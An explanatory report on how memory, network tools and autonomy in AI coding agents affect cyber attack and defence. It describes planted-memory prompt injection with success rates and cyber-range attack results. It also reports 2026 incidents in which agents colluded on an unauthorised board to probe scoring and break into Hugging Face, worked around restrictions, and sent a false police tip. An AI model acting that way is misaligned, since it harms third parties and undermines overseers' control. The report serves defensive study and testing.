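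More memory does not always help an agent. Most of the models that Hu and colleagues tested did best with five retrieved lessons, and adding more tended to make their performance slightly worse. Agents may also ignore their notes. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 automated hacking systems and found that one often wrote notes but read them in only two of its recorded runs. In one of those runs, the notes misled it into repeating a useless line of attack.

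There seems to be no similar test for sorting security alerts or responding to a break-in, where knowledge of one's own network should matter most, and no matched test of a real attack campaign lasting weeks. The evidence supports giving repair agents memory, but the largest supposed benefits of memory for attackers or defenders remain untested.

### Memory-induced tool drift

A harmless memory can cause errors when an agent applies it to the wrong task. Suppose an agent remembers that its user skims novels. When the user later asks it to merge a large product catalogue, the agent might choose a "quick" check of the data instead of a thorough one. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, named this failure and built a benchmark, MemDrift, to measure it.

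MemDrift has 105 scenarios in seven professional fields, including healthcare, finance and software. Each pairs a work task with memories of the user's private life that reveal one of five traits: impatience, thrift, a taste for simplicity, comfort with risk, or a preference for acting independently. The agent does each task with no memories, with neutral memories, and with memories that reveal the trait.

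The researchers then look at the settings in the tool call that matter for safety, security, performance or regulatory compliance. For each kind of memory, they calculate the share of these settings that are worse than in the run without memories. Drift is the share with trait memories minus the share with neutral ones. If a call has four important settings, and trait memories worsen two while neutral memories worsen none, the drift is 0.5.

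Trait memories made all eight models drift, worsening between 38% and 83% of the important settings depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. No attacker wrote the memories, and none contained an instruction to use worse settings. The effect persisted when the researchers used Mem0 and two other memory systems. These often dropped the personal context when saving a preference, so the model later received something closer to a general rule.

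Dabas and colleagues describe MemDrift as a worst-case test. They revised each scenario up to four times to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, so the result does not show how often drift happens in ordinary use. Shared vocabulary also contributed to the drift, because a memory containing the word "quick" can steer the agent towards a setting called "quick". When the researchers used memories that shared no words with the task, 85% of the drift remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4.

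An automated scan flagged 608 of 6,062 public tools as having settings susceptible to drift. The researchers tested copies of 50 flagged tools and produced drift in 42, compared with three of 50 unflagged ones. In one case, memories of a relaxed attitude to risk led the agent to make a project public instead of private, even though it contained regulated health software.

Simple defences helped only partly. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, compared with 7% when the memories were neutral. A filter removed every trait memory from MemDrift, where the line between private life and work is deliberately clear. But on 50 harder cases, the filter also discarded 39% of the memories the agent needed.

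### Planted memories

An attacker can exploit the same mechanism. A malicious document may cause an agent to save a false preference, such as sending all exported files to a particular address.

For this attack to work, the system has to store the false memory, retrieve it in a later session and act on it. Pulipaka and colleagues measured each step with six models. When the memory was meant to trigger an action and the model controlled its own memory, GPT-5.4 stored it in 97% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5%. Retrieval depended mostly on whether the later task was related to the memory. The system retrieved 94% to 98% of planted memories for related tasks and 13% to 18% for unrelated ones.

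Agents shown a planted memory during a related task acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases. When failures at the earlier steps are included, the attacker succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model and setup, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. Even Claude, which seldom stored such memories, acted on 60% of those it was shown. One stored memory could therefore affect many later tasks.

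Some defences worked well on some models. Better standing instructions, combined with markers around outside text, cut storage of planted content to almost nothing for Claude and Gemini. One set of improved instructions held Kimi K2.6's storage of planted preferences to 6.2%, but an attacker who knew about the defence could raise it to 64.6%. A separate model that scanned documents for hidden instructions also looked promising.

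*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences and found that planted content corrupted their behaviour in 55% to 67% of cases. Content that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than content from the user. This is a particular risk for coding agents, which get most of their information through tools.

In experiments reported in *The Envelope Layer* (2026), keeping a record of past attacks in memory helped agents resist attacks that had failed before, but made those that had succeeded easier to repeat. A developer who discovers a successful attack therefore needs to correct the agent's memory as well as block the source.

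### Memory in commercial assistants

Developers added memory because users dislike repeating themselves and it can make long projects much easier. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of linked tasks across several sessions, in which replacing an active memory with a long record of the conversation cut completion from over 80% to about 45%.

Anthropic introduced memory for teams using Claude in September 2025. Google announced new personalisation features for Gemini together with temporary chats, a privacy control. OpenAI left memory out of ChatGPT agent, although ChatGPT already had it. Privacy controls let users limit what an assistant learns about them, but they do not stop an attacker from using a malicious document to plant a memory in an ordinary session.

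The risk depends on the product's design as well as the model. GPT-5.5 stored nearly every planted preference in a setup resembling ChatGPT's, but fewer in setups resembling Claude's and Gemini's. Pulipaka and colleagues also took attacks that had worked in their experiments and tried them on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, where each assistant stored the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases. This shows that the problem exists outside the laboratory, but not that Claude is as vulnerable as ChatGPT overall, because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded.

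These success rates come from outside researchers. A developer could publish the same measurements for its own product at launch, including how often the product stores, retrieves and acts on a planted memory. A general score for resisting prompt injection is a poor substitute if the test ends with the session.

### Mainly a hijacking risk

Memory can help a malicious user, as Co-RedTeam's results show, but withholding it would not hinder one much, because a user can save notes in a text file and give them to the agent at the start of the next session. An outsider who wants lasting influence over someone else's agent needs that agent to have memory. The risk that memory adds therefore comes mainly from hijacking, though tool drift also adds a risk of error. The main exception is a harmful operation that a user splits across sessions to escape monitoring.

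A test that starts with an empty memory therefore misses the main risk. The coding agent's developer should run the same tasks with no memory, with ordinary project notes, with irrelevant personal preferences and with planted instructions. The developer should also test later sessions, on both related and unrelated work, and check whether they can remove a bad entry without losing useful ones. *MemSecBench* (2026) offers a template because it follows planted content from storage to harm to repair. Every combination of agent and model it tested was vulnerable.

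Memory improves repair enough to justify offering it to customers, provided that it cannot change the agent's security settings. The scaffold should enforce fixed rules on encryption, approvals and network access, so that neither a planted instruction nor an impatient user can loosen them.

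## What greater autonomy adds to attack and defence

The third decision for the coding agent's developer is whether to let the agent run for hours unsupervised. Network access and memory add to what an agent can use, whereas greater autonomy mainly removes a person who might have stopped it. Losing that person may be a greater disadvantage for a defender than for an attacker.

### Levels of autonomy

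Engineers graded automation by level long before language models existed. Liu and colleagues trace the practice to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) sets out five levels, each named after the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | How the user and agent share the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs every action |
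| 2 | Collaborator | They plan and work together, and the user can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

The hypothetical coding agent is at level 4 because it works alone and needs approval only to run commands with lasting effects. If it ran overnight without approvals, it would be at level 5 until morning. A user who approves everything unread can have the same effect. Feng and co-authors list such "meaningless approvals" among the unsolved problems of level 4.

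Autonomy levels are not equivalent across scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several scales, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Yet Feng and co-authors place The AI Scientist, a system that carries out research, at level 5 on their scale. One scale in the comparison reserves full autonomy for a system that can perform all tasks without oversight, while Feng's level 5 requires only that the user no longer takes an active part. A weak agent can therefore be at level 5, so the level alone is a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is.

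### Task length and supervision

Another approach is to measure how much an agent can finish by itself. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its hacking tasks. It then calculates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes when AISI limited how much text it could process. The horizon refers to the expert's time, and the model may take more or less.

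In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or less than threefold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Results from METR, a research group that measures general software work, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

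AISI has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI therefore cannot tell from these tasks how quickly the newest models become unreliable on longer jobs.

Reliability largely determines whether long unsupervised runs are useful. Suppose an eight-hour job consists of 30 steps, and one unnoticed mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about one job in 800. At 99% per step, it will finish 74% of them. A developer could therefore offer overnight runs for a year with little effect on attack or defence, until a more reliable model makes them valuable for both.

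Time horizons measure what an agent can do alone, but people may allow it more or less freedom. Measuring how much they allow requires records of use, such as how long agents run between interventions and how many actions users approve, reject or let through automatically. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a crude public example. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that about 17,000 people controlled its 1.5 million agent accounts, nearly ninety each on average. Nobody can follow ninety busy agents step by step, though the figure does not show how many accounts were active. The coding agent's developer would learn more from its own logs.

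### AISI's simulated network attacks

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

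Later models finished this range and two others. Cooling Tower includes industrial equipment, and Zero Energy represents a better-protected company that does sensitive commercial research.

| Range | Model | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
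| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The first two ranges were easy targets in several ways. The agent started with access to the network, and in The Last Ones, AISI had left a weak route for it to find. There were no active defenders, and the agent was not penalised for setting off alerts. On a real network, a security team might respond to an alert by shutting the intruder out, so an agent that does not try to avoid alerts could do much worse there.

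Zero Energy, a cyber range that the AI Security Institute (AISI) built over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, removed some of these advantages. It has stronger controls and no planted attack route (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Both Astra models still got in by forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before.

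Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Zero Energy has automated protections but no security team watching and responding. The network is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so there are fewer ways in but also less to search. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no passwords. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The result is good evidence that an agent with a foothold can take over a hardened network that nobody is watching, but it does not show whether the agent could stay hidden from a competent security team.

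AISI did not repeat the attacks with a person guiding the agent, so the ranges measure what an agent can do alone, not how much autonomy adds. Two results are still relevant to the coding agent. On The Last Ones, models kept making progress up to the largest budget AISI allowed, so longer runs help an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A five-hour limit would have interrupted all 12 of its runs, but it would also interrupt a long repair, and an attacker could save the agent's notes and continue in a new session.

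Autonomy may matter most because it saves labour. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A criminal who had to guide each step could perhaps manage one such attack at a time. If the agent needed no supervision, the same criminal could start 50 for about $8,400. Defenders save the same labour when they test their own networks, though they have fewer targets to test.

### Agents in real attacks

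In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude in a large espionage campaign that September. Csernatoni and Pawlak attribute the campaign to China-linked groups and call it the first publicly reported large-scale operation of its kind, with foreign governments and critical infrastructure among the targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* says that people took part much less often than in the "vibe hacking" Anthropic had described in August 2025, in which people directed the operations themselves. The consultancy Booz Allen, which sells cyber defence, goes further in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), describing the campaign as "conducted almost entirely by AI".

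People still chose whom to spy on and stepped in at critical decisions. These decisions take little time compared with searching a network, but they require judgement about what the stolen information is worth and how much exposure the attacker can tolerate. Automating these decisions too would save the attacker little work and could make the operation fail.

*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes two later cases. In one, from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. The attacker supplied passwords stolen in earlier incidents. GAO's summary does not specify how much the AI did unprompted, so the case is better evidence that AI helps novices than that autonomy helps them.

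The June case shows more autonomy. Attackers set up a laboratory in which several agents looked for new techniques in security research, tried them against security products in test environments, and reported the results. People designed the laboratory and gave the agents their tasks. Because this was preparation, a failed attempt would alert nobody, and the attackers had little reason to supervise each one.

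A witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) about an attacker who used a team of agents to find and confirm flaws with minimal human oversight. In November, the NCSC attributed incidents in several sectors to "agentic offensive frameworks", software designed for authorised testing. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents exploited no new kinds of weakness and had no tools that a typical attacker lacked. They made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A company that has fixed its well-known weaknesses therefore loses less from attackers' autonomy than one that has relied on attackers not having time to try them.

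### Chismon's argument that defenders need more supervision

In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, published in September 2026, Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot yet answer autonomous attacks with autonomous defence on equal terms. He starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political.

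An attacker's agent can usually tell whether it has succeeded, because the exploit either works or fails. If the network is quiet after a defender's agent blocks a connection, the agent often can't tell whether it stopped an intruder or there was never one. A failed attack may also do the attacker no harm, whereas a defender works on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off remote staff and a bad firewall rule can stop part of the business. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports Chismon's conclusion that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

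Whether a defensive agent should act alone depends heavily on how much damage a mistake would do. Suppose an agent suspects at 3 a.m. that an intruder controls a computer. Let *q* be the chance that it is right, *L* the loss it prevents by disconnecting the computer at once instead of waiting for a person, and *D* the damage if it is wrong. Acting alone is better on average when *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*D*.

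If, for illustration, *q* is 10% and *L* is $100,000, the left side is $10,000. If the computer is an office laptop and *D* is $500, the right side is $450, and the agent should act. If the computer runs a factory and *D* is $200,000, the right side is $180,000, and the agent should alert a person instead. For an attacker, a wrong guess often costs only a few dollars in model fees, so a guess is worth making even when it is very unlikely to be right.

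Chismon's own advice fits this reasoning. Under the NCSC framework, defenders judge an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The framework recommends starting with low-risk work, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts.

#### Defences that already act alone

Email filters and antivirus programs have acted without approval for decades. Quarantining one message or file affects few people, and someone can undo it. Automatic defence on a larger scale has gone badly wrong. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers. Both examples fit Chismon's argument, because how much autonomy is acceptable depends on what the action can break.

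Language-model agents can also defend networks in simulations. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded in 41% to 100% of cases against undefended networks, but in at most 55% when other agents defended them. In one military scenario, a defender running Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. On a simulated company network, it tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%. Some defences cost as little as $1.31 per session.

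These results weaken any claim that agents lack the skill to defend. They do less to address Chismon's main worry, which is the damage a defender does by mistake. Disconnecting half of a hospital's network could keep a nurse from a patient's records, but doing the same in a simulation has no such consequence. A fairer test would include simulated employees and customers and deduct points for every legitimate task the defender interrupted.

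The finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found and patched flaws in source code without human help, and Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, expects automatic patching to spread across industry and government, according to Defense One (2026). A repair agent can work on a copy of the code and keep the old version in case the new one fails. The program's tests give it a reasonably clear measure of success, and its mistakes are reversible until someone installs the patch. Chismon's argument is therefore strong for agents that respond to attacks on live systems, but much weaker for coding agents that repair software before release.

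Some attackers also have reasons to limit autonomy. Axios reports that US Cyber Command, which runs American military operations online, is testing different degrees of oversight but has ruled out fully autonomous deployment, and that people outside the command worry a model could hit civilian infrastructure. Any attacker who needs secrecy also has a reason to supervise its agents, since one conspicuous mistake can expose months of work. The imbalance between attackers and defenders is greatest when the attackers are criminals who go after many weak targets and do not care which of them notice.

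Regulation could widen this gap. GAO's policy options include requiring human authorisation for consequential actions by AI security tools, and restricting autonomous AI in such functions until someone has certified it. Criminals would ignore both rules. The rules may still be sensible where an error could shut down a hospital, but their drawbacks grow as attacks get faster. An on-call engineer who needs 30 minutes to respond is quick enough to stop an intruder who needs 15 hours, but not one who needs ten minutes. Faster attacks increase *L* in the inequality, and at some point even a risky automatic response becomes the better choice.

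The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system of agents that will look for and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. According to Chismon, making such agents safe enough to act alone is an unsolved research problem, and organisations should not wait for a solution.

### Unintended actions in 2026

In July 2026, in one of the year's worst known failures of autonomy, OpenAI's agents left an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face with no criminal involved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

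The AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own during a cyber test. It had given agents internet access, as an attacker would, and had the models' usual cyber safeguards switched off. In a small number of runs, the agents acted against real people outside their task. AISI says some of this activity took place on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and broke the site's terms of service. AISI paused its riskiest tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it then tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them.

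Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. In most cases across the industry, the models used basic methods such as trying exposed passwords. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, said the testers in three of the incidents, including AISI's, made the same mistake of starting an agent without fully monitoring it in real time.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic (2026) reported in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. In one case, a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026), the police system marked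 the tip as spam, but the police objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

#### Why these cases do not fit a misuse assessment

A misuse assessment that starts from a list of likely attackers would miss all of these incidents, because the people who started the agents had permission to run them and would have passed any identity check. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue more generally that security frameworks built around human adversaries and identifiable operators will work poorly for autonomous systems.

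Refusal training is also a poor safeguard against agents that work around restrictions to finish legitimate jobs, because it responds to harmful requests and these agents may have received none. The persistence that leads to this behaviour also makes an agent useful for unattended overnight work. A repair agent that stopped at the first error message would do no harm, but it would be useless for that work.

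Wider use by honest customers can also cause more accidents even if vetting keeps the number of criminals low, because every additional customer adds unsupervised runs. If one overnight run in 100,000 did serious damage, 10,000 runs a night would cause such damage about every ten days, however carefully the developer had vetted the customers. A developer that gives defenders autonomy first could therefore reduce misuse but increase accidents.

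The incidents also make it harder to sort uses into offensive and defensive. Most happened while people were testing models for dangerous abilities, which is defensive work. An assessment that counts all such work as a benefit would leave out the harm to Hugging Face.

These cases are an imperfect guide to ordinary products. Several involved hacking tasks, which programmers fixing a payroll system would not give their agent, and AISI had turned off safeguards that public versions have. But Anthropic's internal use was closer to a customer's, and coding agents run into restrictions every day, from missing permissions to sites they cannot reach.

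The coding agent's developer can test for this risk before allowing long runs. The developer would give the agent ordinary jobs that it cannot finish within its permissions, such as one that needs a password it doesn't have, and count how often it stops and explains the problem. Each job should be run for ten minutes and then for ten hours, since a longer run gives the agent more chances to find a way around its permissions. The tests should run on a closed network with imitation websites, so that a failure harms nobody.

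If the agent usually stops, the developer could allow overnight work on a copy of the code, with a live monitor that can end the session. The NCSC recommends such an emergency shutdown and deciding first how much autonomy a system needs, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. Open network access should wait for much stronger results. An agent that breaks its limits inside a sandbox can ruin a night's work, but with an open connection it can also damage other people's work, and they may not find out for two months.

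## Whether attackers or defenders gain more overall

A new agent feature can help defenders in a controlled test and still leave the world's software less secure, because attackers may adopt it faster or defenders may never install the fixes it produces. The offence-defence balance is how easy a technology makes attacking relative to defending. The idea comes from the study of war, where the political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that when attacking is easy, countries feel more threatened by each other and have more reason to strike first.

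### How the balance changes with scale

Older definitions treat the balance as a fixed ratio, where an attacker might need to spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. Suppose a country can afford a wall along only half of its border. The wall achieves little because an invading army can go around it. If both countries double their spending, the wall covers the whole border, and the defender is safer even though the invader's army is twice as large.

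Searching for software flaws can work in the same way. Suppose a program has *N* flaws that nobody has found. An attacker and the defenders search it separately, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defenders miss. If the attacker finds *A* flaws and the defenders find *D*, the attacker can expect to have *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws. The fraction is the chance that the defenders missed any particular flaw.

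| Flaws found by each side | Chance that the defenders missed a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

Both sides are equally good at searching in every row. Better tools help the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws, and after that they help the defenders. When each side finds only one flaw, they have probably found different ones. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that the two sides rarely find the same flaw, so defenders gain little by searching. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives the same result at low levels of effort, but once the defenders find nearly every flaw, the attacker has almost none left to use.

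The effect of a better agent therefore depends on how thoroughly people have already searched the software. An old control system that nobody has audited may be near the top of the table, while a browser that several AI models have searched may be near the bottom. The model also supports giving defenders access first. If the attacker finds five flaws and the defenders find nine, the attacker has 0.5 usable flaws on average instead of 2.5.

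### What the example assumes

In the simple model, the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. In practice, attackers and defenders may use the same AI model, or models with similar training, and so find many of the same flaws. This would help the defenders. If both sides found exactly the same flaws, the attackers would have none to themselves at any level of effort.

The model also leaves out new flaws added during the search, which is unrealistic when AI writes a growing share of software. Talos, Cisco's threat research unit, expects the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through old code (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). That may be true of old code, but defenders reach the bottom of the table only if they find flaws faster than programmers and their agents create them.

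The most important assumption is that defenders fix every flaw they find before an attacker uses it. If they fix only a share *f* of these flaws in time, the attacker's expected number of usable flaws becomes *A* × (*N* − *fD*)/*N*, where *N* is the total number of flaws, *A* is the number the attacker finds, and *D* is the number defenders find. With ten flaws and equal effort, the result depends heavily on *f*.

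| Flaws found by each side | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 4.95 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

In the right-hand column, better tools never start to favour the defenders. With equal effort, the attacker's total begins to fall only when each side has found more than *N*/(2*f*) flaws, which never happens if *f* is one half or less. By May 2026, maintainers had patched only about 14% of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. This early count shows how far repair can lag behind discovery, though many of the remaining flaws were probably fixed later.

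Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss a case in which defence never catches up with attack. Suppose a warship fires missiles to intercept incoming ones, and each interceptor has a fixed chance of missing. If both sides fire twice as many missiles, twice as many incoming missiles get through. The same could happen in software if a large share of patches always failed to reach the computers that need them.

### Forty-four effects and no single answer

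*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, nine that defenders do, and 48 other claims about cyber conflict, then considers how AI might change each. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, lists 44 possible effects and concludes that nobody can say whether AI will favour attackers or defenders in general, because some effects help attackers and others help defenders. Seven of the 44 could each help either side. For example, AI might write code that is "more or less secure".

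The answer also depends on what people measure. A technology might reduce the number of successful attacks while making each one more damaging, or prevent attacks only by forcing everyone to spend more on security. Lohn even counts the nuisance of remembering thirty passwords as a burden that strong attackers impose.

Four of the effects bear directly on tools, memory and autonomy:

- **Testing updates (tools).** An agent could help administrators work out how an update will affect their own systems. Lohn sees more room for AI to help defenders here than in writing patches, because installing a patch often takes much longer than developing it.
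- **New targets (memory).** An AI system that keeps track of its owner's statements, behaviour and preferences is worth stealing. So is a coding agent's memory of a customer's unrepaired flaws.
- **Less need for remote control (autonomy).** An attacker usually has to send instructions to software inside the victim's network, and defenders may notice the traffic. An agent that makes its own decisions needs fewer instructions, so it could work even in a network with no outside connection.
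- **More computing power for defenders (autonomy).** An agent hiding on a victim's computer has to make do with little memory and processing power, or else contact a larger model elsewhere and risk detection. Defenders can run the best model they can afford and give it all the data it needs.

The last two effects partly cancel out. An attacking agent can avoid suspicious traffic by running on the victim's machine, but it will then probably be weaker than the agent defending the network. As small models improve, this defensive advantage may shrink.

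Lohn calls these assessments preliminary and does not estimate how large each effect is, so counting how many favour each side would not show which side gains more. A developer deciding on one feature has an easier question than Lohn's, because it needs to know only which of these effects the feature would change and for which customers.

### Why repairs lag behind discoveries

AI has sped up finding flaws more than fixing them because finding them is easier to automate. Someone can run a thousand agents on a thousand programs, and each agent can often confirm a flaw by making the program fail. A maintainer then has to read the reports, decide which are serious, and write a fix that doesn't break something else. Ee and Kraprayoon warn of a "vulnpocalypse", in which AI finds flaws faster than people can deal with them. They compare it to the Covid-19 pandemic, when patients arrived at hospitals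 faster than staff could treat them.

Installing the patch adds further delay, because the organisation has to test it with its own software and find a time to restart the affected machines. Lohn points out that updating one service too often can make others that depend on it unstable. For some hardware flaws, the only remedy is a software change that slows the machine down, and the owner may prefer to leave the flaw unfixed.

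Britain's NCSC finds that even attackers linked to foreign states often get in through flaws that the victim could already have patched. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the agency's head, Richard Horne, blamed decades of "doing tech on the cheap", including running systems that their makers no longer support and for which there may be no patch.

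#### Hospitals, utilities and small firms

Counting flaws overstates the work of installing patches, because one update can fix hundreds of them. An office whose computers all run the same operating system may need only one restart a month. A hospital has a harder job because its scanners, heart monitors and laboratory machines come from many suppliers, and each may need its own update and tests. A utility may have to wait for planned maintenance to restart a pump controller.

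Suppose a hospital can test and install 20 updates a month. If AI helps its suppliers find more flaws and they release 50, the hospital falls behind by another 30 every month, even though each supplier has made its product safer. Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, so until the hospital installs the fix, it may be more exposed than before the supplier found the flaw.

The hospital can reduce the danger by choosing which updates to install first. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends considering whether attackers are using a flaw, how exposed the affected machine is, and how much the organisation depends on that machine, as well as the flaw's severity score. This should help a great deal, since attackers use only a small share of published flaws. But a hospital cannot know which flaws they will use next, and tracking which flaws are being used takes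 time its staff may not have.

Lohn thinks AI could help small firms more than it helps large companies, which already have skilled security teams. Small firms have simpler systems but often employ nobody to look after them. Much of the work takes a long time but isn't difficult. The main US government guide to securing information systems is almost 500 pages long, and an agent could carry out many of the standard measures in it, though someone still has to check the agent's work.

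### What happened in 2026

According to Martin, software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but by 22 September nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Before June, Microsoft's monthly releases covered about 100 flaws on average. The September release covered 975 and the October release 1,415, according to Hinton. Attackers had already used three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand flaws in October alone.

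By one count, the number of publicly recorded security flaws passed 100,000 on 13 November. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) cites Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck, who attributes most of the increase to the use of AI to search for flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing accounts for 442 of the published flaws, about 0.5%, so most of the increase came from other sources.

To see whether attacks have kept pace with published flaws, analysts often use a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, kept by CISA, the US cyber defence agency. By October, Talos found that published flaws had risen 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list had risen only 37%. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) gives a later total for the list, and 0dayNews' *CISA KEV additions by month* lets readers compare the autumns of 2025 and 2026.

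| Count | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published flaws (KIberblick, citing CVE.ICU) | 48,150 in the full year | 97,664 by 14 November |
| Additions to CISA's list (KBY Technologies) | 224 | 324 by 27 November |
| Additions to CISA's list, September to November (0dayNews) | 58 | 118 |

The figures in the last row no longer support the reassuring picture from September, in which attackers were falling far behind. CISA added about 25 flaws a month from January to August 2026 and about 39 a month from September to November. The autumn total was twice that of autumn 2025, roughly matching the growth in published flaws. These numbers are small, so a few busy weeks can change them a lot.

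VulnCheck finds that the share of published flaws that attackers use has stayed at about 1.4%. This is also less reassuring than it looks, because if the number of published flaws doubles, the number in use doubles too. A doubling is hard to reconcile with the 37% rise that Talos reported, but VulnCheck and CISA may use different evidence to decide that attackers have used a flaw.

Other reports suggest the same. In early November, officials still saw no rise in exploitation to match the rise in discoveries, though Horne warned that one could come within months. On 24 November, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency blamed easily available attack software combined with cheap open models or "illegal API resellers", who sell access to commercial models without permission. According to Martin, one such attack program was reportedly behind a break-in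 at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it. The NCSC believes established security practices could have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

Defenders gained from AI too. GAO found in November that AI helps them spot flaws in source code and search large amounts of network data quickly. A British government project that used AI to look for weaknesses in the government's own networks began as a four-week trial and went on to find hundreds of possible problems, some critical. But the experts GAO consulted described high costs, a shortage of people with AI skills and difficulty fitting the tools into existing systems. They added that there are no widely accepted criteria for judging how good generative AI is at attack or defence. Without such criteria, nobody can work out which side has gained more.

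#### The December warning

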